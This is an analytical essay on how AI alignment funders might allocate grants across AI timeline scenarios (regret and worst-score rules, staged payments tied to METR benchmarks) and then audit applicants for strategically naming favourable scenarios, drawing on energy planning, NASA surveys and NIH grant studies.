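Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves that this problem arises more generally. When the decision is how much of something to buy and the cost curves are convex (they never bend downwards), two extreme scenarios determine the answer under either rule. The other scenarios don't affect the answer unless one becomes more extreme than those two.

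The same thing happens if the fictional funder divides its money between evaluations and theory. With constant returns, giving 80% to evaluations and 20% to theory cuts the maximum regret from 4 to 3.2, the lowest that any mixture of the four agendas can reach. The short and long timelines both produce a regret of exactly 3.2. The medium timeline, at 1.6, has no influence, so the funder could spend months refining its scores for that timeline without changing the split.

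Zachary also points out that when options are compared by regret, the choice between two can depend on a third. This doesn't happen with worst scores. If no monitoring group applies to the fictional funder, the best score on the short timeline falls from 9 to 7. Interpretability's maximum regret drops to 3 while that of evaluations stays at 4, so interpretability moves into first place even though neither agenda's scores have changed. An interpretability advocate could therefore gain by persuading the funder to leave monitoring out of the call.

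Ranking by worst score has a different weakness, because a single hopeless scenario can decide the ranking. Suppose the funder adds a scenario in which alignment is almost impossible, interpretability scores 1 and all the other agendas score 0. Interpretability alone would then have the highest worst score, because of one point in a scenario where hardly anything helps. The regret ranking wouldn't change, since no agenda could fall more than one point short of the best score there.

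British electricity planners have relied on regret for years. In 2015 National Grid, which then ran the country's electricity system, used it to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios and variants. Zachary found that two minor variants at the extremes, one with low demand and the other with a cold winter, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. Leaving out the government's reference scenario made no difference. The method did little harm in this case, since giving all 19 equal probabilities produced 48.0 gigawatts. But the two results were close partly because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced between the extremes.

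National Grid presented the method's independence from probabilities as a benefit. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, think the evidence for using the method is weak. They argue that a planner who leaves out a scenario because it seems too unlikely has already judged its probability, and might as well ask how to use that judgment better. The same is true of an alignment funder who refuses to list AI built on undiscovered principles as a scenario.

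The planners' successors now put more of the uncertainty into simulations and compare fewer separate scenarios. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), the shorter list made the regret calculation give a less cautious answer than the government was used to. The system operator therefore added 0.4 gigawatts by hand to its recommendation for 2027–28, bringing it to 5.0 gigawatts. The panel supported the addition but called it ad hoc and asked for a more formal method.

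The panel also assumes that any system operator will be inclined to buy too much capacity, since it would share the blame for a blackout but doesn't pay for spare power stations. But the panel found no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited its position. An alignment advocate who helps to write a scenario list has a similar conflict of interest and probably faces less scrutiny.

Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend asking independent experts to design scenarios, partly because planners tend to choose ones they already know how to handle. That would help here too, if the experts have no agenda in the round. A funder who already has scenario weights can also require a minimum score in every scenario and use the weights to rank the agendas that qualify. An extreme scenario could still disqualify an agenda, but it couldn't make a weak one win. If the reserve accepted only agendas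 with no score below 4, for example, interpretability and evaluations would qualify, and evaluations would win by 6.74 to 6.00.

### Releasing money when agreed events occur

A funder can pay part of a grant now and agree in advance which event will decide what happens to the rest. It may then not have to settle every argument about the future at the start.

The committees that rank US telescopes and space missions every ten years call such agreements decision rules. In the 2010 astronomy survey, support for one medium-sized space mission depended on whether other telescopes first detected a faint pattern in the oldest light in the universe. The 2013 survey of solar and space physics listed three cuts for NASA to make, in order, if its budget fell short: shrink or delay certain larger missions, scale back a planned increase in small ones, and delay new money for a research programme. By the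 2015 financial year, NASA had reached the third cut.

A 2015 review by the National Academies concluded that the best rules are if-then statements that nobody has to interpret. A rule about preserving "balance" is hard to apply unless someone has defined the word. The review also noted that agencies had so far used rules only for bad news, and recommended adding some for good news, such as a larger budget.

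The survey for the 2020s put conditions on its largest projects. NASA has to complete a technology development programme and then hold a review before it begins formal work on a six-metre space telescope to look for habitable planets. For a new array of radio telescopes, the National Academies wanted a successful prototype, cost studies and commitments from any foreign partners before construction. Committee member Keivan Stassun told SpaceNews that if a mission stalls, NASA can bring in another from the list.

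The U.S. Code also requires NASA to ask each survey committee which conditions or events, such as a large rise in costs or a scientific advance, would justify reopening its ranking. Other experts review progress halfway through the decade. Under the instructions in the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey*, the latest group must consider the contingencies that the astronomy survey described but may not change its priorities. An alignment funder could similarly have someone with no power to re-rank the agendas check whether such an event has occurred.

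Here is how a rule might look for a two-year theory grant of £500,000:

*Pay £200,000 at the start. If METR reports by 31 December 2027 that a public AI model has a time horizon above 160 hours at 50% success, move the other £300,000 to the short-timeline budget, where the group may compete for it. Otherwise, pay the group the £300,000 in January 2028. If METR stops publishing the figure, a named outside forecaster decides whether a model has passed the threshold.*

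The rule makes a convenient scenario less profitable for someone who doesn't believe in it. A theorist who privately thinks a model is 80% likely to pass the threshold in time can expect £200,000 + 0.2 × £300,000, or £260,000. One who puts the chance at 40% can expect £380,000. The first may still apply, since £260,000 is a lot for a small group, but the grant now favours people who expect slower progress. The payment depends on METR's measurement, which the grantee can't influence, whereas a rule based on her own yearly forecasts would reward her for making them optimistic.

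This creates uncertainty for the group, which may be unable to offer a researcher a two-year contract when more than half the money depends on a test result. The threshold is also only a rough proxy for the timeline, because a model might pass it years before AI can automate all AI research. And advocates who can't influence the result will try to influence the threshold, with theorists arguing for 500 hours and monitoring groups for 80.

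Staged release suits short-timeline work much less well. By the time an event confirms that AI is arriving early, there may be too little time to hire anyone. The funder therefore has to pay for monitoring before that confirmation, and hold back money mainly from projects that can wait. It could also approve a runner-up in advance, so that the £300,000 doesn't sit unused for six months while staff run another call.

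A written rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. New Space Economy reports that a 2024 review found NASA had not consistently followed the Earth science survey's decision rules when money was tight. Putting the rule in the grant agreement would make it harder for staff to ignore and for the grantee to renegotiate.

### Whether work for one timeline helps on another

All these designs depend on how much an agenda achieves outside the scenario it suits best. In a 2026 forum debate about timelines, one participant argued that most people should focus on short ones, partly because such work transfers fairly well to longer timelines and rarely does much harm there. Work for long timelines, in this view, transfers less well to short ones. If that is right, a funder could give short-timeline work a larger share of the budget than the weight assigned to short timelines, and lose little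 if AI came late.

Some of this is plausible. A team that builds monitors in 2027 will have trained engineers and learned what goes wrong with real agents, and both would still be useful in 2035. A theory that needs fifteen more years is of little use in 2028, unless AI systems can finish it, as Vladimir_Nesov hopes.

One argument against planning only for short timelines is that the world may change a lot before AI arrives. Nine years ago nobody had a large language model to monitor. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, with different technology and under different laws, and a monitor designed for today's agents could be useless. If everyone prepares for 2028 and AI arrives in 2040, nobody will have started slow work such as founding a research field. Short-timeline plans can also do harm. One critic complained that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing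 the technology forward, though this is a stronger objection to building more capable models than to monitoring them.

The two sides also start from different forecasts. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AI will arrive within five years would expect a five-year project to lose about a fifth of its value. At 50%, the chance that the defender of short timelines gave for the full automation of AI research, the expected loss is about half. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that short-timeline work has special advantages but argued for a balanced portfolio.

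Neither side has shown how much past safety work stayed useful as AI changed, so a funder should be wary of building a general bonus for short timelines into its budget. In the invented example, if monitoring work stayed useful enough to score 5 on the long timeline instead of 2, it would tie with evaluations on the weighted score, the worst score and the maximum regret. Monitoring groups would therefore have a strong reason to claim that their work transfers, which is hard to check.

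When applicants claim that their work suits several scenarios, reviewers can ask which results would still be useful in each one. "Our monitoring research will remain relevant" deserves little credit. Reviewers can score a more specific proposal, such as one that promises a public record of how agents evaded their monitors and explains who would use it after those agents were obsolete. They should also ask theorists which of their results would be useful if the timeline were short.

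### When each design suits a funder

A funder can combine these designs, for instance by holding back part of the long-timeline budget until an agreed date.

| Design | Suits a funder that | How an advocate can still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | Has good proposals for every scenario and expects returns to fall as one agenda gets more money | Argue for a larger share for one scenario |
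| Separate budgets with a reserve | Also knows of agendas that do fairly well everywhere | Claim that specialised work transfers |
| Worst score | Wants some benefit in every scenario and had outsiders write the list | Add a scenario in which rivals fail |
| Maximum regret | Can't agree on weights, but has fixed its lists of scenarios and agendas | Add an extreme scenario or remove a rival agenda |
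| Staged release | Makes long grants and can name a public event that would change its mind | Push for a convenient event or threshold |

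## Checking a finished funding round for scenario shopping

None of these designs removes every reason to shop for a scenario, so a funder will want to check afterwards whether applicants did. The funder might be able to tell from patterns across a few hundred applications, but not from signs in a single one. No alignment funder seems to have tried this. The methods here come from studies of US health and science grants, and the alignment figures are invented.

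### Coding the applications

Staff first record which scenario each application names. For the four-agenda funder, the codes would be short, medium and long, plus "none" and "more than one". Staff should code rejected applications too, because if favourable scenarios swayed the panel, they would be overrepresented among the winners. *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data* (Ikeda and Thakur, 2025) notes that US agencies usually reject 4 to 12 applications for each one they fund, and that outside analysts can't see the rejected ones. A funder has its own rejected applications on file.

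If the application form had a box for the scenario, coders only need to check that the text agrees with it. Otherwise they have to infer the scenario from the text. "This theory needs fifteen years" could mean that the applicant expects AI to arrive late, or only that her project would be useful if it did. Coders need written rules for such cases, and they shouldn't see the ranking, because it might lead them to code doubtful cases the way they suspect.

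Two people should then code the same random sample separately. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of applications on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. Suppose they agree on 88 of 100 applications, and each codes 40% as short, 30% as medium and 30% as long. Then pₑ is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34, and kappa is 0.82. If each had instead coded 90% as short and 5% as each of the others, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.35, because they would agree on 81.5% of applications by chance.

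*Mapping public health research across the National Institute for Health Research 2006–2013* says a kappa above 0.8 generally indicates good reliability. Its two coders reached 0.94, disagreeing on six of 200 projects, but they only had to decide whether each project was public health research. Identifying which scenario an applicant has in mind is harder. If kappa is low, staff should rewrite the rules and test them on a new sample.

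NIH's Office of Disease Prevention is more thorough. Three analysts code each project alone and then agree on a final set of codes, and staff scientists recheck 10% to 20% of each week's work (Vargas, Schully and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality*). A funder with a few hundred applications could do something similar.

### What text-classification software can do

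NIH also uses software to sort its funded research into more than 280 categories, according to NIH's *The Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization Process*. The software counts the scientific terms in a project's title, abstract and aims, and compares the result with a list of terms for each category. A project goes into a category if its match score passes a threshold set by NIH experts.

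An alignment funder could use a similar tool to sort proposals by agenda, since interpretability and agent foundations have different vocabularies. It would be much less useful for sorting them by scenario, because "AI will probably arrive by 2029" and "AI probably won't arrive by 2029" contain nearly the same terms.

Even for research topics, NIH's prevention office found that the system lacked the detail to classify studies, so the office turned to human coders (Villani, 2018, *Development of a New Method to Characterize the Portfolio*). It still uses machine learning to decide which projects the coders should focus on. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, analysts coded 71% of the projects that the software predicted were prevention research. They also coded 5% of the rest, which let them estimate how much prevention research the software had missed.

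A small funder probably wouldn't receive enough applications to train such software. *Analysis of the health economics portfolio* describes a classifier that was trained on 234 positive examples and 3,898 negative ones. That is about five times the number of applications AISI received.

Large language models don't need training examples, and they can distinguish a prediction from its denial. *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (Coute, Toy and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify grants by whether they concerned blood clots in veins. On 163 grants, agreement (kappa) was 0.95 between two people, but 0.71 when the model was included. If 0.71 is roughly the average of the three pairs, the model's agreement with each person averaged only about 0.59.

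Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues (2026), in *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts*, got a result more favorable to AI. Human raters gave ChatGPT's descriptions of what was new in each project 4.47 out of 5 for detail, against 3.33 for descriptions by trained people. However, the ratings didn't test whether a classification was correct, and longer descriptions tended to score higher. Both studies used old models. Current ones should do better, but a funder should still compare a model's codes with those of its own two coders before relying on the model.

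Applicants can also choose their words to influence how the software classifies their proposals. NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, has told applicants that the accuracy of the NIH categories depends on their including the most relevant terms. Any such software classifies only the text, so it can't detect whether an applicant believes what she wrote.

### Why a simple count misleads

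Once the applications are coded, staff can count how many name the scenario that best suits their agenda. They should define "best" before looking at the data. In the four-agenda table, for example, evaluations score 7 on both the short and medium timelines, so staff must decide whether naming either one counts.

Many honest applicants chose their agenda to fit the timeline they expect, so they would name their best timeline more often than the 33% expected if they picked one of the three at random. If 62% of applicants named their best timeline, that alone would not prove shopping.

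Applicants also sort themselves when they decide where to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) summarises research by the Harvard economist Kyle Myers on NIH calls for work on particular topics. Scientists were far more likely to apply if a call closely matched their existing work. Being among the closest 1% of matches had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call that announces a long timeline will attract theorists who already believed in one.

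So the 62% might include no shoppers. To find out, the funder needs to know how many of these applicants would have named the same timeline without seeing the ranking.

### Comparing applicants with themselves

A funder can estimate this by following groups that apply to two calls with different rankings. Suppose the funder rescores the agendas between calls, and the timeline on which interpretability scores best changes from medium to long. Among the interpretability groups that applied both times, 18 named the long timeline only in the later call and 6 named it only in the earlier one. If nothing had pushed groups either way, those numbers should be about equal, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

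The groups may have changed their forecasts for reasons other than the ranking, though. If METR's November report had come out between the calls, many would have changed them for good reasons. Staff can allow for this by looking at agendas whose best timeline stayed the same. If the groups behind those agendas moved towards the long timeline just as often, the new ranking probably wasn't the cause.

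Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Science under Threat* to study US agencies' lists of unwelcome words, which the agencies began enforcing in February 2025. They compared economists at universities that rely heavily on NSF funding with economists elsewhere, before and after the lists appeared. The chance that a paper's abstract used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points more for economists at the NSF-reliant universities. The drop remained when they compared each author's papers with that author's earlier ones.

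The change didn't come from papers that acknowledged NSF money, which suggests that researchers were thinking about future grants. Alignment researchers who apply to several funders could adapt in the same way, so their applications to another funder may not show what they would have written without the ranking.

A funder can also check whether applicants change their scenario within a single call. It asks for the scenario in a short expression of interest, publishes the ranking, and asks again in the full proposal. Applicants also revise proposals for other reasons, so for comparison, staff should track changes to an answer that the ranking shouldn't affect, such as which AI models a project will study.

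BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports a study with this kind of control. Researchers compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 NIH grants. Words on lists of politically sensitive terms disappeared from the 2025 abstracts at ten times the rate of other words.

The same study shows that it can be hard to decide when the "before" period ends. Across all new NIH grants, the use of listed words halved between October and November 2024, around the presidential election but before the new government took office. Researchers may have anticipated the change, or the grants awarded in those months may have covered different subjects. Alignment applicants who know that a ranking is coming could also adjust early.

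Coders should also be careful with copied wording. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* found that 138 of 139 promotional terms common in NIH applications also appeared in NIH's own calls. An applicant who starts writing "late arrival" after the funder does may have changed only her phrasing.

### Randomising what applicants see first

The best test is to randomly assign each applicant to name a scenario either before or after seeing the ranking. Without random assignment, staff may compare different kinds of people. *Focus on sex differences in grant applications*, for instance, compares proposals that different researchers submitted to two Dutch health programmes, only one of which asked applicants directly about sex differences in the people they would study.

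In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) randomised the size and length of hypothetical grants they offered to US professors. They judged that an experiment with real grants would cost too much, but an experiment that only varies the order of two questions costs almost nothing.

Both groups should see the same list of scenarios, so that they differ only in whether they have seen the ranks. The form saves the first answer for the audit. Applicants who answered before seeing the ranking are then shown it and may change their answer, so that everyone has the same chance to respond to it. The final answer must count as much as usual, because people have little reason to shop if they know their answer won't affect their grant.

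Suppose 100 applicants answer before seeing the ranking and 100 answer after. In the early group 45% name their best scenario, and in the late group 62% do. The difference is 17 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. Dividing 17 by the unrounded standard error gives z ≈ 2.4. If the ranking had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would appear less than 2% of the time.

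The funder now has a baseline, which the simple count lacked. About 45% of applicants would have named their best scenario anyway, so showing them the ranking accounts for only 17 points of the 62%. That estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 31 points. If the true effect is 17 points, a test of this size will miss it about one time in three. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take nearly 400 applicants in each group, about as many as AISI's whole round could have supplied.

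Several things could spoil the test:

- **A leaked ranking.** If half the early group had already seen it, their figure would rise to about 53.5%. The difference would shrink to 8.5 points and z to about 1.2. Staff should assign whole organisations to one group or the other, since colleagues talk, and allow for the fact that this makes the estimate less precise.
- **Applicants who can guess the ranking.** A theorist hardly needs a table to know that late arrival suits theory. Shoppers like her will name the long timeline in either group, so the difference will miss them.
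- **Coding errors.** If the true figures are 45% and 62% but coders get one application in ten wrong, they will record about 46% and 60%, and z will fall to about 1.9.
- **Dropouts.** Some applicants may give up after seeing that their agenda ranks badly. Asking for the scenario and showing the ranking in one sitting would reduce this, and staff should report how many left each group.

Real learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The ranking may contain information, and an applicant who changes her answer because of it isn't shopping. But if she learned something about when AI will arrive, applicants working on other agendas should have learned it too, and their answers should move in the same direction. If theorists move towards late arrival while monitoring groups move towards early arrival, self-interest becomes a better explanation.

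But applicants might instead learn where their own projects would do most good, and theorists and monitoring groups could then honestly change their answers in opposite directions. A large funder could add a third group that sees the reviewers' reasons without the ranks. If its answers shift as much as those of the group that saw the ranks, the reasons may have persuaded people. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a shopper can often work out the ranks from the reasons.

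### Relabelling a project or changing it

An applicant who switches from the long timeline to the short one may have changed only the label, or she may have changed the work too, perhaps by dropping a ten-year proof and preparing partial results for AI systems to finish. The funder may have published its ranking partly to encourage such changes to the work.

Recent events at NIH show how easily a label can change without the research changing. Under NIH's *Staff Guidance* (2025), software flags grants with terms that might conflict with the agency's priorities, and staff then review each flagged grant. The guidance says that renegotiating a grant is not just "changing words" and usually requires changing parts of the work too. But in Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026), an NIH program director said that if the software flagged "diverse perspectives",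 staff could justify the phrase or the researcher could change it to "various perspectives", which leaves the research unchanged.

Word counts can't show whether applicants changed their research or only how they described it. *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (Government Executive, 2026) reports an analysis by the news site Grist, which found that NSF grants with "climate change" in their title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. That doesn't reveal how much climate research stopped and how much continued under another name. The sociologist Joanna Kempner had the same problem after an earlier dispute over sexuality research, according to Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* Scientists had removed controversial words from their titles and abstracts, so she couldn't use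 keyword searches to find out whether funding had dropped.

Rohner and colleagues also checked the full text of papers, which would catch an economist who had reworded only the abstract, but not one who used a synonym throughout.

Real changes of direction appear expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied NIH calls that each set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners' later papers were closer to the call's topic, so the money changed their work, but the effect faded after four to five years. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change what they study by 30%.

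If many alignment groups switch timelines for the chance of a £500,000 grant, most of them have probably relabelled their work without changing much of it. However, Myers studied biomedical scientists, who may have laboratories full of specialised equipment. An alignment researcher who works mainly on a computer could find it easier to change what they work on, though nobody has measured this.

In the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) concludes that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of redirecting people. Myers and Tham found that realistic changes of about 15% to 30% in a grant's size or length shifted researchers' chances of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. They think grant terms have more effect on who applies. If a funder's portfolio changes after it publishes a ranking, the reason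 may simply be that different people applied.

To look for redirection, staff can remove every mention of the scenario from each proposal and ask coders to judge from the aims, methods, staffing and budget which timeline the plan suits. If more applicants name the short timeline after the ranking appears but the plans look the same as before, the applicants have relabelled their projects. The randomised test can't detect redirection because applicants have already designed their projects by the time they fill in the form.

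Staff can also check the papers published a year or two later, but they should compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2024) notes that applicants tend to publish on the ideas they proposed whether or not they get the money, so a winner who does the short-timeline work she promised might have done it anyway.

### Acting on a positive result

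Before changing anything, staff should find out whether shopping affected the grants. They can rank the round's proposals again using only the reviewers' scores and the fixed weights. If nearly the same projects win, the shopping did little harm, but if the winners change, the panel has probably been rewarding the scenarios that applicants named.

In that case the funder should revise the form. It could ask for the scenario before it publishes the ranking, or hide the answer from the panel and keep only the applicant's scores for every scenario. The weights may also need revising. If most of the extra answers are for one timeline, staff should check whether its weight depends on arguments from people whose agenda it favours, and correct any mistake before the next call. They should not increase a timeline's weight because many applicants named it.

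The funder should publish the totals, the coding rules and the kappa, even if it finds no effect. It should combine small agendas, because a percentage based on four theory groups would point to particular people. It should also tell applicants from the start that it will study their answers.

Staff shouldn't use the result against individuals. Of the 62 applicants who named their best scenario after seeing the ranking, about 45 would have named it anyway, assuming the ranking led nobody to switch away from their best scenario. A funder that accused all 62 of shopping would be wrong about nearly three in four of them, and perhaps also about some of the other 17, who may have learned something from the ranking.
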